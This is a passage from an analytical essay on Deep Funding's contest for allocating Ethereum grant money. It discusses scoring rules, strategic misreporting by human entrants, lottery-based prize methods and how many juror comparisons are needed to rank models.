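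Fitting may not improve the allocation enough to be worth this trouble. In the example, the fitted shares of 52% and 48% give a score of 0.1237, while an equal split gives 0.1239. The organisers could have given the best five or ten submissions equal weight and probably lost little accuracy. But the prize rule uses the fitted shares to measure how much each entrant contributed, so it would not have worked with equal shares.

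### What the organisers did in the trial and in GG24

The organisers had described the method in more than one way. On the project's website, *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement*, they wrote that the "model(s)" closest to the jury would distribute the funds, which allows for one or several. On another project page, they promised that the single best model would allocate the $170,000. The advertised prizes also differed. Gitcoin lists $40,000 for the model that agreed best with the jury and another $40,000 for the best open-source submissions, while the website offered $50,000 in total.

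In the trial, the organisers set the allocation with the winning model alone instead of the announced blend. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* gives no reason for the change.

The organisers seem to have kept the blend as a basis for prizes. According to Deep Funding's *Dependency Graph*, the project's main code repository, they awarded the $30,000 for provisional rankings, "composite model contributions" and write-ups. Five write-ups won $2,000 each. If that money came from the same pool, $20,000 remained for the other two categories.

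Two entrants' results fit this reading. duemelin reports a score of 0.004 on the final leaderboard. This is more likely a 0.4% share of the blend, worth at most $80 out of $20,000, than a squared error, since the best fit to the training data had an error of 4.22. kwachunling was in the top ten on the provisional ranking but got no points on the final one. He blames overfitting, and he may be right, but an accurate submission can also get a zero share if others contain the same information. This could also explain duemelin's small share, because several other entrants had fitted weights directly to the jury's comparisons.

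A single winner has practical advantages over a blend. People can read one method, rerun it and take complaints to its builder. It is also easier to apply to new repositories. Entrants submit a file of weights for a fixed list, so a blend of ten entries couldn't give a weight to a project outside that list until all ten builders had rerun their models. The organisers complain that such files prevent reuse and want future entrants to submit working bots. They may have kept to one model because they needed to use it again for GG24.

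The disadvantage of using only the winning model is that the allocation can change abruptly when two models are nearly tied. Entrants 1 and 2 differ by 0.027 in score, but they give A 50% and 73% respectively. In a fund of $350,000, choosing one over the other changes A's funding by about $80,000. An equal blend would give A 62% whichever entrant came first. With one winner, the allocation depends on which comparisons landed in the test set, a concern that the entrant innotech-ai raised.

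For GG24, the organisers also used the winning model to choose 80 of the 201 candidates. Manual checks then removed 27 of the 80. The 44 repositories carried over from the trial skipped both steps. Once the list was final, the organisers used the model again to set the starting weights in the seed-repository market. An algorithm by Niemerg set the starting weights for the dependencies.

The model's winning score in the contest showed that its ratios among well-known projects were close to the jury's. Choosing 80 projects out of 201 was a different task, because the model had to be right about projects near the cut-off, which were likely to be small and obscure. The project ranked 81st received nothing from this fund, however close it was to the one ranked 80th.

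Traders can correct the model's starting weights, but they can't buy a repository that the model left out. Their trades make the market act as a blend of models, and Yeung and colleagues explain that a model's influence grows with the money backing it. Trades totalled only $1,500 at the time of the organisers' update, so many starting weights had probably moved very little.

### Selecting a model and then rescaling it

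Two weight vectors can put repositories in the same order and still divide the money differently. The organisers expect the value of projects to follow Zipf's law, under which the second project is worth half as much as the first, the third one-third as much, and so on. Across 98 repositories, this would give the leader 19% of the fund, or about $68,000, whereas Foundry led the GG24 market with 3.3%, or $11,550.

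Gasquez suggests using a small number of well-tested comparisons to choose the final model, instead of deriving every weight from the jury. The organisers would commit in advance to a secret list of projects for the jury to compare and reveal it after entries closed. Once they had chosen the model closest to the jury, they would use the same comparisons to correct its scale with a single number, a. They would raise every weight to the power a and rescale the results to sum to 1. A value above 1 spreads the weights further apart, and a value below 1 pulls them together, but the order never changes.

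If the organisers fit a by least squares on logarithms, it equals the sum of (model's log ratio × juror's log multiplier) divided by the sum of the model's squared log ratios. For the two entrants in the example:

| | Entrant 1 | Entrant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score as submitted | 0.294 | 0.321 |
| Best value of a | 1.58 | 0.70 |
| A's weight, before and after | 0.50, 0.59 | 0.73, 0.62 |
| Score after rescaling | 0.153 | 0.115 |

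Rescaling improves both entrants and reverses their order. Entrant 1 wins on the submitted weights, but entrant 2 had the better pattern of ratios and had merely stretched them too far. Organisers who chose the winner by the ordinary score and rescaled it afterwards would end up with the worse allocation. Gasquez avoids this by choosing the model with a measure that doesn't depend on scale. One of his candidates is a Bradley-Terry model with a fitted a, which sets the probability that a juror prefers A to B at:

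wₐᵃ / (wₐᵃ + w_bᵃ)

where wₐ and w_b are the submitted weights of A and B.

The proposal suits Deep Funding, which has few juror comparisons. Fitting a separate weight for each of 98 repositories means estimating 97 numbers, and a chain of comparisons has to link all the repositories. Rescaling estimates only one number, and the comparisons don't need to connect because the model supplies the rest. Gasquez estimates that about 600 well-chosen pairs would reduce the relative error on the judged weights to 10%, whereas 2,000 pairs spread over 128 projects would leave it at 20%. The first jury produced about 650 comparisons in nine months, so only 600 is realistic. But for repositories the jury never compared, the allocation would depend entirely on the chosen model and on the assumption that the same correction suits large and small projects.

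Gasquez's related proposal, *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, recommends using jurors' comparisons to test whole allocation methods against each other, always including a simple baseline. The organisers could use such a test to compare the single winner, an equal blend and a rescaled model on juror answers that none of them had used. Their account of the trial doesn't include such a test.

Whether a is fitted to jurors' choices or to their multipliers also affects how concentrated the money becomes. The Bradley-Terry version uses only the choices, so disagreement among jurors makes the allocation more even. Suppose a model gives A three times B's weight, and jurors pick the higher-weighted option in such pairs 63% of the time. The fitted a is then about 0.5, and the ratio falls from 3 to 1.7, even if every juror who preferred A thought it far more valuable. With multipliers, exaggeration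 by jurors makes the allocation more concentrated. If the first jurors overestimated differences, as Niemerg argues in *Lessons from Building Verdict*, and doubled each one on the log scale, a would double too, and a ratio of 3 would become 9.

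## Three views of what the score should reward

The people who run, enter and review Deep Funding disagree about whether the score should reward entrants for finding a correct multiplier, which may differ from the one a juror gives. When Niemerg says that jurors exaggerate, he assumes that a correct multiplier exists. If a juror answers 5, an entrant who predicted 5 has correctly predicted the juror's opinion, but the answer is an exaggeration only if the juror should have given a lower figure.

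### Predicting the jury is the purpose

The organisers usually present Deep Funding as a prediction task, as in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*. The fullest argument that prediction should be its whole purpose almost certainly comes from Devansh Mehta, one of GG24's three operators. The organiser who makes it describes himself as leading the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, and the Greenpill Podcast (2025) gives Mehta that title.

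Mehta starts from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's definition that an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. It is hard to observe what a system is trying to do, but Mehta's version requires a model to accurately predict the operator's decisions, which a contest can check. Models that do so gain influence, and the others get none. In Deep Funding, the jury is the operator, and influence means a say in where the money goes.

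Mehta illustrates this with two imaginary companies. In one, a single AI model trained on the executives' data decides who gets promoted and which projects get attention, and nobody can change it without permission from a core team. In the other, any team or outside contributor can enter a model, and all the models answer questions the executives face, such as how much money each department should get. The executives decide some of these questions themselves, then rely on the models whose answers came closest to their own decisions. Mehta compares these executives to a shopper who can go to another vegetable seller when the first one raises his prices.

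He has also proposed the method for Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to misleading posts. Only about 10% of posts with a request for a note ever get one, and it takes five hours on average. Models would predict which posts will get a note, and the organisers would check the predictions two days later. If the best models proved reliable, reviewers could look first at the posts those models flagged, which might cut the delay to half an hour while still leaving the decision to people.

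The case for treating Deep Funding the same way is that dividing this money is largely a question of values. Ethereum needs programs that run the network, languages for writing applications, and standards that keep everything compatible. Download counts can't settle how many dollars the standards should get for each dollar that goes to a language. In duemelin's fit to the jury's answers, the largest weight went to the repository of Ethereum Improvement Proposals, which consists mainly of documents. A measure of how many programs import a repository's code would have put it near the bottom. If the jury supplies the values and the models only apply them at scale, a model that contradicts the jury's answers on this point has failed, even if its data is good.

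Some entrants have interpreted the task this way. For GG24, Mmezirim combined each repository's counts of stars, forks and watchers on GitHub, and took their logarithms because people tend to perceive differences in size as ratios. He then doubled the scores of core projects such as go-ethereum and Solidity, and multiplied those of developer tools by 1.3. He presents these multipliers as guesses about what the jury cares about.

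### Contribution is the purpose and the jury is a noisy instrument

Mehta also co-wrote, with Yeung and others, the clearest statement of a different purpose. They begin by criticising another grants programme, Octant, for giving an Ethereum analytics dashboard called growthepie as much in one funding period as Protocol Guild, whose members maintain the software that runs the network. They want projects to earn money for their contribution instead of for success at "social games". On this view, an allocation can be mistaken even if the people who made it are satisfied with it.

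They therefore give each repository a true weight, which they say nobody can measure in practice, and keep it separate from the jurors' estimate. With w for the true weight and b for juror bias:

average jury estimate = w + b

Any one jury's estimate will also differ from this average by an unpredictable amount. Yeung and colleagues expect this noise to be large because the jury is small, and they warn that the bias may be large too.

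Suppose a repository's true weight is 5%, and juries drawn from the same pool would put it at 3%, 6% or 9% equally often. The average is 6%, so the bias is one percentage point and the rest is noise. A trader whose payout depends on the next jury's estimate can't know which of the three it will be, so the most sensible price is 6%. That price is closer to the true weight than an estimate of 3% or 9%. This is why Yeung and colleagues call their market a "denoisifier" of juror scores. They also argue that the bias can disappear from the price if traders know nothing about it, which is a much stronger claim.

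People who regard the jury as an instrument also want to improve it. They suggest having analysts study a repository in depth and leaving the final evaluation to separate judges. Specialists and generalists could also both give scores, with priority for the scores on which the two groups agree. Proponents of this view think work on the jury should be as rigorous as work on the prediction mechanism.

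The name of the 2025 contest fits this purpose better than Mehta's. It was "Quantifying Contributions of Open Source Projects to the Ethereum Universe", and at least one entrant took it literally. An early proposal in duemelin's thread would have scored about 15,000 repositories on five kinds of evidence:

- development activity;
- how many other repositories depend on them;
- their use on the blockchain itself;
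- their fit with Ethereum's plans;
- how often developers and researchers mention them.

The proposal does not mention jurors. Its aims include finding libraries that need a security audit and drawing attention to undervalued projects. People rate an undervalued project too low, so a model that perfectly reproduced their ratings could never find it. This is a strong reason for the score to reward more than agreement with a jury.

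People who agree that the purpose is to reward contribution can still disagree about which contribution to count. The team innotech-ai, writing from Bhutan, asks whether the money is a reward for past work or a way to help Ethereum grow. If it is meant to help Ethereum grow, they would base part of each project's funding on the value they expect another dollar of work to add. An ageing project with many competitors would then get less than its history suggests, even if it had done a lot for Ethereum.

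Yeung and colleagues don't keep to this purpose throughout. Their summary describes the goal as predicting a repository's value "if they were to be judged by a jury", which is Mehta's purpose. They also intend the jury's assessment to take precedence over the market price for repositories with volatile prices or signs of manipulation. This is a practical reason to use the jury, but if the market does remove noise from the jury's scores, relying on the jury would put the noise back for those repositories.

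### The data and the rule need repair first

Gasquez has a similar long-term goal to Yeung and colleagues. In his notes, he describes Deep Funding as an evolving set of tests for "truthfully estimating public-goods value". People would specify what a good allocation looks like and collect the data, and any method could compete to produce that allocation. Progress would come mostly from improving the tests. He objects that the present test doesn't yet measure what anyone wants it to.

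As his main evidence, Gasquez reports that anyone could have reached the top three on the 2025 leaderboard by fitting weights to the public file of juror answers, an approach that he says "doesn't generalize at all". Such fitting requires no theory of what jurors value and no knowledge of what the software does. innotech-ai joined with about five hours left, fitted weights to the available answers, and were at first in first place. They knew they had overfitted, because by then the organisers had added the answers behind the public ranking to the file. duemelin chose direct fitting on principle, and described it as replacing the prediction of human taste with a system of constraints to solve.

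Niemerg, another of GG24's operators, places more of the blame on the questions. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he suggests that some of the first jurors' disagreement reflected real philosophical differences about what Ethereum values, and that some came from the difficulty of an unfamiliar task. The recorded answers look the same in either case, but Mehta's argument supports training a model to learn the jurors' values, whereas confusion about the task is noise that Yeung and colleagues would want to remove.

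Niemerg had trouble finding better questions for jurors. He originally asked each juror to name the least valuable repository, to set the bottom of that juror's scale, but people found this uncomfortable and he dropped it. He also hoped jurors could name a project about as valuable as a given one, since close comparisons are the most informative, but they found this harder than judging random pairs. He now recommends that no project receive money until someone associated with it has completed the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, though they would all have an interest in the result.

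Gasquez would change the questions more drastically. He prefers to ask jurors only which of two repositories is more valuable, not how many times more valuable, and to choose pairs according to what the organisers still need to learn. He would also filter out erratic jurors and make identities public so that jurors can build reputations. He suggests possibly rating jurors by how close they come to the final weights, but notes that this would favour average opinions. He also suggests letting developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights, so that a funding body could choose among them.

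innotech-ai sees the handling of the data as a question of trust. They ran the jury's application locally and read its source code to learn how the organisers divided the answers between training and testing. The code didn't perform the split, and they couldn't find the procedure described elsewhere. They don't accuse anyone of choosing a convenient split, but they argue that a mechanism presented as neutral shouldn't leave room for that suspicion.

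Not all the volunteers who studied the first jury's answers were so discouraged. kronosapiens found that two jurors who saw the same pair of seed repositories agreed on the winner 63% of the time, and that agreement about dependencies was much higher. Niemerg treats a similar level of disagreement as a problem to solve, but kronosapiens sees meaningful signal in the results and thinks the method is ready for wider use. In GG24, however, an entrant named David, apparently Gasquez, described the jury's signal as even sparser and weaker than before.

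Gasquez adds that the organisers have no process for finding out whether the weights are any good once they have set them, and more data wouldn't solve this. Researchers in image recognition could score a program by how often it recognised objects correctly, and he asks what the equivalent is for Deep Funding. He wants the organisers to state falsifiable hypotheses, including that Deep Funding allocates money better than the alternatives.

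### The reviewers' disagreement in 2025

The five people who reviewed entrants' write-ups for the 2025 prizes disagreed on the same question. They are also called "jurors" in the thread where duemelin and others posted, but their job was to assess the write-ups, not to compare repositories.

Niemerg had entered this contest himself, using a language model to simulate each juror. The second reviewer liked the idea and thought it might have produced the best model if it had worked perfectly. But he or she called it "gaming the system", because the goal was a model that calculates repository weights. The third reviewer put the entry in the top five and considered it much more generalizable than training on a small number of juror answers.

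Another entrant, Oleh_RCL, added data from GitHub and social media and combined several models. The first reviewer objected that the entry tried to do better than the jurors, when the purpose of the contest was to scale their decisions by mimicking them. The second reviewer thought the entry's discussion made sense.

Niemerg had attempted exactly what the contest asked for, judging by the first reviewer's standard, but the second reviewer's standard supported Oleh_RCL's decision to look beyond the jury. An entrant who read both sets of comments could not have told which approach to take next time.

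The disagreement probably did little harm to either Niemerg or Oleh_RCL. All the reviewers thought Niemerg should have presented his work better, but they gave him a special prize of $500. Several found too little technical detail in Oleh_RCL's write-up to judge it. The committee gave most weight to insight. The leaderboard had separate prizes, so the committee's opinions didn't change anyone's score. But the organisers had apparently never given the reviewers a common definition of success.

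### Where the views part

The views part on four points: honest reporting, sample size, exploitable feedback and juror bias.

Suppose an entrant believes that a library deserves 4% of the fund but expects the jury to give it 1%. If the purpose is to predict the jury, the score should reward a submission of 1%. But if the purpose is to measure contribution, the fund needs the entrant's own estimate, and a rule that penalizes the entrant for submitting 4% is a bad rule.

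Sample size matters in all three views, for different reasons. Mehta needs enough comparisons to identify the model closest to the jury. Yeung and colleagues accept a small jury as long as the people predicting it cannot anticipate its errors. Gasquez doubts that the comparisons so far support reliable weights.

Entrants can learn something about the jury's hidden answers from a public ranking during the contest. If the goal is prediction, using the ranking to learn what jurors generally care about is legitimate research, but memorising their answers to particular pairs would defeat that goal. If the goal is to measure contribution, both kinds of learning can raise a score without improving anyone's knowledge of the software. Gasquez sees an entrant's success by such means as a reason to redesign the test.

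Mehta's argument and the one he wrote with Yeung and Lesaege conflict most directly over juror bias. If jurors consistently favour famous projects, a model that has learned to do the same predicts the jury better but is further from the true weights. Niemerg would first want to know whether jurors favour those projects because they value them more or because they have never heard of the others.

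## Whether an honest estimate earns the best expected reward

Under a proper scoring rule, entrants get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. In Deep Funding, the relevant belief is what an entrant expects the jury to say, even if the entrant thinks a project deserves more or less. Whether an honest estimate earns the best expected reward therefore depends on whether the rule is proper for that belief and on which summary of the belief it rewards. It also depends on the prizes, which can give entrants a reason to aim for something other than the best expected score.

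### What squared log error asks for

Suppose an entrant thinks a juror is equally likely to call A and B equal or to call A 10 times as valuable. The log of the multiplier is then either 0 or 2.30, and its average is 1.15. If the entrant submits a log ratio of x, the expected squared error is:

(x − 1.15)² + 1.33

The 1.33 is the variance of the juror's answer, which no submission can reduce. The first term is zero only when x is 1.15, a ratio of 3.16. The same algebra works for any belief, so squared log error is proper, and the submission that minimizes expected error is the average log multiplier under that belief.

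A ratio of 3.16 gives A 76% of whatever the pair receives, but the entrant could honestly summarise the same belief in other ways. A juror who calls the two equal implies a 50% share for A, and a juror who says 10 times implies 91%, so the average share is about 70%. The average multiplier is 5.5, which would give A 85%. An entrant who honestly submits the average share they expect, 70%, has an expected score 0.08 worse than if they had submitted 76%. If the pair receives $20,000, those two answers differ by about $1,100.

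With more than two repositories, the best submission also depends on which pairs the entrant expects the jury to judge. Suppose an entrant expects the jury's average answers to be the three conflicting ones from the earlier example (A is 4 times B, B is twice C, and A is 3 times C). The best submission gives A 63% if the jury will judge every pair equally often, but 73% if it will judge only A against B and B against C, even though the entrant's opinion of the repositories is the same. Because Verdict lets jurors nominate their favourites, entrants should fit the ratios among famous repositories most closely and accept larger errors elsewhere.

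### What Huber loss and absolute error ask for

If the entrant thinks there is a 60% chance that the juror says "equal" and a 40% chance of "10 times", a ratio of 2.5 minimizes the expected squared log error. The best ratio is 1, the median answer, under absolute error on the log ratio, and 1.9 under Huber loss with a threshold of 1. With the original 50-50 belief, every ratio from 2.7 to 3.7 minimizes the expected Huber loss, so there is no single best answer.

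According to the later entrants, GG24 uses Huber loss only to fit the jury's weights and scores entries by absolute error. For any one repository, the best report is then the median of the entrant's belief about its fitted weight, the value that the fitted weight is equally likely to be above or below. In the originality contest, the best report is likewise the median of the entrant's belief about the jury's average.

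Originality scores can each take any value between 0 and 1, but weights must sum to 1, and an entrant's median estimates of the weights may not. Suppose one of three repositories will get 80% and the other two 10% each, and the entrant has no idea which will get the 80%. The median for each is 10%, which leaves 70% of the fund unassigned. Giving each repository a third has an expected total absolute error of 0.93, the same as picking one at random to get 80% and giving the others 10% each. Squared error would strongly favour equal thirds, but under absolute error the entrant has no reason to prefer them to the random pick.

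In general, an entrant minimizes expected absolute error by submitting the same percentile of their belief about each repository's weight, chosen so that the weights sum to 1. These beliefs usually have a long upper tail, since a project expected to get 1% might get 5% but can't get less than 0%. The medians then sum to less than 1, so the best percentile is above the 50th. The weight added to the medians tends to go to the repositories the entrant is least sure about.

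### A prize for first place

All of this assumes that entrants want the best expected score, but an entrant competing for a single prize wants the best chance of coming first.

Under the earlier 50-50 belief, if the organisers score only one comparison and all n entrants submit 3.16, they tie and each wins with probability 1/n. If one entrant submits 10 instead, that entrant wins whenever the juror says 10, which is half the time. With 30 entrants, this raises their chance of winning from 3.3% to 50%, even though it doubles their expected squared error from 1.33 to 2.65.

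The others can do the same. Once half the entrants submit 1 and the other half submit 10, none of them can gain by switching, and an honest entrant at 3.16 can never win. If the winner's weights set the allocation, A gets either 50% or 91% of the pair's money, although every entrant's honest answer was 76%.

Scoring more comparisons weakens this incentive, but more slowly than one might expect. Suppose 29 entrants submit identical honest weights and the thirtieth deliberately differs from them. The organisers score 221 comparisons, as in the trial, and the jurors' log multipliers miss the honest estimates by about 2.05 on average, as in duemelin's best fit. If those misses are independent, the thirtieth entrant's chances are roughly:

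| Typical change to the thirtieth entrant's ratios | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| None | 3.3% |
| A factor of 1.1 | 36% |
| A factor of 1.35 | 14% |
| A factor of 1.65 | 3.5% |

The thirtieth entrant gains by not having to share its wins, as the other 29 do. Real entrants don't submit identical weights, so the gain in practice would be smaller. But at least two GG24 entrants in Anas's thread built their weights from the organisers' baseline file, and this tactic could still work when submissions start from the same numbers.

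The tactic fails when there are only two entrants. An entrant who copies the other wins half the time, and one who moves away from an honest rival wins less than half the time. This agrees with *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024), which finds that two competitors will report almost honestly if both think they could win and are uncertain enough about the result. The paper suggests that this finding may apply to data-science contests with noisy leaderboards. Deep Funding has that noise, but its trial had 30 entries rather than two.

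Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, found that two forecasters who predict a single event and care about both their score and beating each other typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. For quantities on a scale, the best dishonest answer can be less extreme. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of a number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If three forecasters all report 0.5, each wins a third of the time. If the other two stay at 0.5, a forecaster who reports slightly less wins almost half the time, but one who reports 0 wins only a quarter of the time. The originality contest would have the same weakness if entrants agreed on a repository's likely score.

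Contestants have used this strategy. In 2017, Andrew Landgraf won a contest on the data-science competition platform Kaggle to predict the results of American college basketball games. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. According to *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021), that contest had 442 forecasters and the equivalent of 2,278 yes-or-no events. The trial had about a tenth as many held-out comparisons.

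Honest corrections can easily look like this kind of exaggeration. collinsaondongu concluded from his improving GG24 scores that the rule rewards confident predictions, but his first weights were probably flatter than the jury's. By contrast, someone who exaggerates to win a prize accepts a worse expected score for a better chance of first place.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can make honesty strictly the best strategy if the reports and outcomes alone determine the winner. Such a contest has a finite number of possible results, while an entrant can choose among infinitely many reports, so some dishonest report must do as well as the honest one. They instead propose awarding the prize by a lottery in which better scores give better odds.

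The method is called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting. It first puts scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. With n entrants, each entrant's chance of winning is:

1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the other entrants)

These chances always sum to 1. Entrants can't change the others' average score by changing their own report, so they can improve their odds only by raising their own expected score. *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* (Kilgour and Gerchak, 2004) introduced this idea for payments between forecasters. With several events, ELF averages the chances over all of them.

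ELF makes honest reporting strictly the best strategy, however closely the events are related, but it is poor at picking the best entrant. With n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect entrant among 30 would lose more than 93% of the time.

Deep Funding's squared log error makes this problem worse because it has no upper limit, while ELF needs scores between 0 and 1. If the organisers capped entrants' ratios at 1,024, the limit on the first jury's multipliers, the largest possible squared error would be 192, and they could divide errors by that. But an entrant who scored 4.2 when everyone else scored 5 would then have a 3.35% chance of winning instead of 3.33%. GG24's sum of absolute errors suits ELF better because it can't exceed 2. An entrant who beat the others by 0.1 would have a 3.5% chance.

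Deep Funding could draw the prizewinner by lottery and still use a blend of the models to divide the fund. Witkowski and colleagues point out that their methods leave organisers free to combine the forecasts however they like. This would keep entrants honest as long as they cared about the prize and not about whose weights were used.

### How many comparisons a lottery needs

Witkowski and colleagues also offer a version, I-ELF, that holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. More accurate entrants win more lotteries on average, so with enough events the most accurate entrant almost always wins the prize.

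Frongillo and colleagues showed that I-ELF needs far fewer events than the original proof required, and proposed a second method, multiplicative weights. It selects an entrant with a probability proportional to:

exp(η × total score)

The organisers choose η. When η is small, no single event changes an entrant's chance of winning by much, and that chance rises almost linearly with the score, so honest reporting is nearly optimal. Specifically, any report more than 4η from the entrant's belief does worse than some other report, whatever the other entrants do. Organisers could get a similar result by adding random noise to every total and picking the highest.

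The proofs cover yes-or-no events, which entrants predict with probabilities and which the organisers score by squared error. In Deep Funding, the closest equivalent would be predicting which repository a juror prefers, without the multiplier. For 30 entrants, the proofs give these numbers of events as enough to pick, with 95% confidence, an entrant whose mean squared error is within 0.1 of the best:

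| Way of choosing the winner | Incentive to be honest | Events that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total score | None guaranteed | 1,300, if entrants are honest anyway |
| I-ELF, original proof | Exact | 1,300,000 |
| I-ELF, Frongillo and colleagues' proof | Exact | 112,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | Reports within 0.01 of belief | 142,000 |

Above about 40 entrants, multiplicative weights needs fewer events than I-ELF, because its requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of entrants. Fewer events may be enough in practice, since the proofs allow for the worst case. The target is also lenient, as an entrant who is off by 30 percentage points on every event would still score within 0.1 of a perfect one. The trial's 221 comparisons are so far below the required numbers that neither lottery guarantees anything about the winner's accuracy.

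A larger η would give entrants with better scores a bigger advantage in the lottery, but would weaken the guarantee of honest reports. With the table's η of 0.0025 and 221 events, an entrant whose average score was 0.05 better than a rival's would be only 3% more likely to win. Raising η to 0.1 would make that entrant three times as likely to win as the rival, but the guarantee would allow reports 40 percentage points away from what entrants believe. Frongillo and colleagues see a reason to choose an even smaller η than accuracy requires. If entrants can still gain from strategy, they are tempted to spend time studying their competitors when they could be improving their predictions.

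Entrants may also care about later rounds, because the organisers used the trial's winning model again in GG24. Frongillo and colleagues show that their method still keeps reports close to beliefs when forecasters plan ahead over many rounds. *No-regret incentive-compatible online learning under exact truthfulness with non-myopic experts* (2025) extends I-ELF to achieve exact honesty in that setting.

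### Whether juror comparisons are independent

Under I-ELF, an honest estimate is only guaranteed to earn the best expected reward if the entrant believes that the result of one event would tell them nothing about the others. But one juror comparison can tell an entrant something about others. A juror who gives one very large multiplier will probably give more, and an answer that puts Solidity far above one tool suggests that Solidity will also rank above similar tools. The AI suggestions that GG24's jurors see could also push many of them in the same direction.

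The organisers could treat all of one juror's answers as a single event and hold one lottery per juror. This would solve the problem of jurors' personal habits, but not the problem of tastes or AI suggestions shared between jurors. It would also leave few events, because GG24 had only about 50 jurors at the time of the organisers' update.

GG24's two-stage rule makes separate lotteries harder to justify, because a single new answer can change all the fitted weights. The organisers could treat the whole weight vector as one event and use ELF. An honest estimate would then earn the best expected reward, but chance would largely decide the winner.

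Multiplicative weights also relies on independent events. Frongillo and colleagues further assume that an entrant wouldn't change their belief after learning what others reported. That assumption isn't realistic in Deep Funding, where an entrant may well think that a rival who maintains Ethereum software knows more about the jury. ELF's guarantee covers entrants who would change their belief.

If comparisons are closely related, adding more may not help identify the best entrant. Witkowski and colleagues give the extreme case in which every event is a copy of the first, so a thousand events contain no more information than one. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) looks for a measure of correlation that organisers could use to determine when they can still select a good forecaster.

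*WOMAC* (2025) tries to remove the noise that makes gambling worthwhile. It shows that if the organisers can score everyone against the truth instead of a noisy outcome, then for a wide range of beliefs, an entrant does best by being honest when the others are honest. Since organisers rarely know the truth, it proposes estimating the truth from the entrants' predictions.

This method would probably not suit Deep Funding as it stands, because entrants who start from the same baseline file would agree with one another for reasons unrelated to the jury.

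### Paying by share of a blend

The prize rule announced in 2025 paid entrants by their share of the blend. If the organisers choose the shares that best fit the juror comparisons, this rule has much the same weakness as a prize for first place. With one scored comparison and the 50-50 belief, an entrant who submits 10 while everyone else submits 3.16 gets the whole blend if the juror says 10, and nothing otherwise. With 221 comparisons and 29 identical rivals, an entrant who contributes only noise, with ratios that differ from the rivals' by a factor of 1.65, would collect about 11% of the pool on average, three times what an honest estimate would earn.

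More comparisons would remove the reward for noise, but not every reason to misreport. Suppose the right log ratio for each pair is the sum of two unrelated parts. Entrant 1 knows only the first part and entrant 2 knows only the second, which varies four times as much (measured by variance). If both are honest, the best-fitting blend gives them 20% and 80%, or $6,000 and $24,000 of a $30,000 pool. Each can do better by misreporting while the other stays honest:

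| What the entrants submit | Entrant 1's share | Entrant 2's share | Blend's squared error, before juror noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 20% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Entrant 1 doubles all log ratios | 25% | 75% | 0.5 |
| Entrant 2 halves all log ratios | 0% | 100% | 2.0 |

Entrant 2 gains by understating because the blend must then include more of that submission to reach the right ratios. The entrant takes the whole pool but makes the allocation much worse. Entrant 1's exaggeration improves the blend. Witkowski and colleagues cite a similar result from 2013, in which a simple average of strategic forecasts was more accurate than one of honest forecasts. They add that better ways of combining forecasts usually beat simple averaging and can make use of honest reports.

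Paying entrants in proportion to their scores doesn't always make an honest estimate the best strategy either. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has an 80% chance of happening, and they split a prize in proportion to their quadratic scores. If one reports 80%, the other does best by reporting about 70%. When the event doesn't happen, both scores are low, so the same lead in score earns a larger share of the prize.

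Kilgour and Gerchak's method avoids this. The organisers could use the ELF formula to divide the money directly, without a lottery, and entrants who want only the highest expected payment would report honestly. But a $30,000 pool would pay 30 entrants about $1,000 each, almost regardless of the quality of their entries. Beating the others by 0.8 in squared log error would earn an extra $4, and beating them by 0.1 in GG24's absolute error would earn an extra $50. People could also earn more by opening duplicate accounts.

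The organisers could also use the probabilities from multiplicative weights as shares of the blend and of the prize pool. Under Frongillo and colleagues' assumptions, this would keep entrants' reports close to their beliefs. But it would not give extra credit to an entrant who knows something the others don't, which was the main attraction of fitted shares.

### Entrants with a stake in a repository

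The lottery proofs assume that entrants care only about winning. A maintainer of a listed repository also cares about its weight, and if the maintainer's submission sets the allocation, the repository's funding may be worth more than the prize.

Suppose a maintainer honestly expects the jury to give their repository 2% of GG24's $350,000, but submits 10% and shrinks all the other weights in proportion. If this submission wins and sets the allocation, the repository gets an extra $28,000 before passing on its dependencies' share. The cost in score depends on the rule. Assuming that the jury is equally likely to judge any pair among the 98 repositories, the expected increases are:

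| Change to own repository | Extra money if the submission wins | Added squared log error | Added absolute error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 10% | $28,000 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 0.2% to 1% | $2,800 | 0.05 | 0.016 |

Under absolute error, the penalty grows with the amount of money the maintainer would take. Under squared log error, the penalty is about the same whether that amount is $2,800 or $28,000, and it is small because only about one comparison in 49 involves any given repository.

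The lotteries that keep ordinary entrants honest offer almost no protection against a maintainer who inflates their own weight. Under ELF, an entrant's chance of winning barely changes with their score, so a maintainer could multiply their own weight by five and be nearly as likely to win as before. This is a strong reason to use the lottery only for prizes and set the allocation by other means.

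Blending the models limits how much any one entrant can take, but entrants still have an incentive to submit dishonest estimates. With 30 equal shares and plain averaging, the maintainer who submits 10% gains about $930 for certain, the same average gain as a one-in-30 chance of $28,000. Log averaging would reduce the gain to about $400.

Deep Funding gives itself some protection by requiring entrants to explain their methods. In GG24, an entrant who doesn't post a write-up is ineligible for every prize, and the committee gives extra credit for open code that others can rerun. A maintainer who inflated a weight would have to justify it in public or hide it inside a model. The organisers could also ignore each entrant's weight for any repository that entrant works on and use the other entrants' weights instead. They would need to know who maintains each repository, and a maintainer could still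 enter through a friend.

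## What a few hundred comparisons can show about competing models

In the 2025 trial, the organisers ranked 30 entries on 221 held-out comparisons. Given how much the jurors' answers varied, that was about enough comparisons to distinguish a perfect model of the jury from an equal split, but far too few to rank the leading entries reliably.

### The first jury's answers

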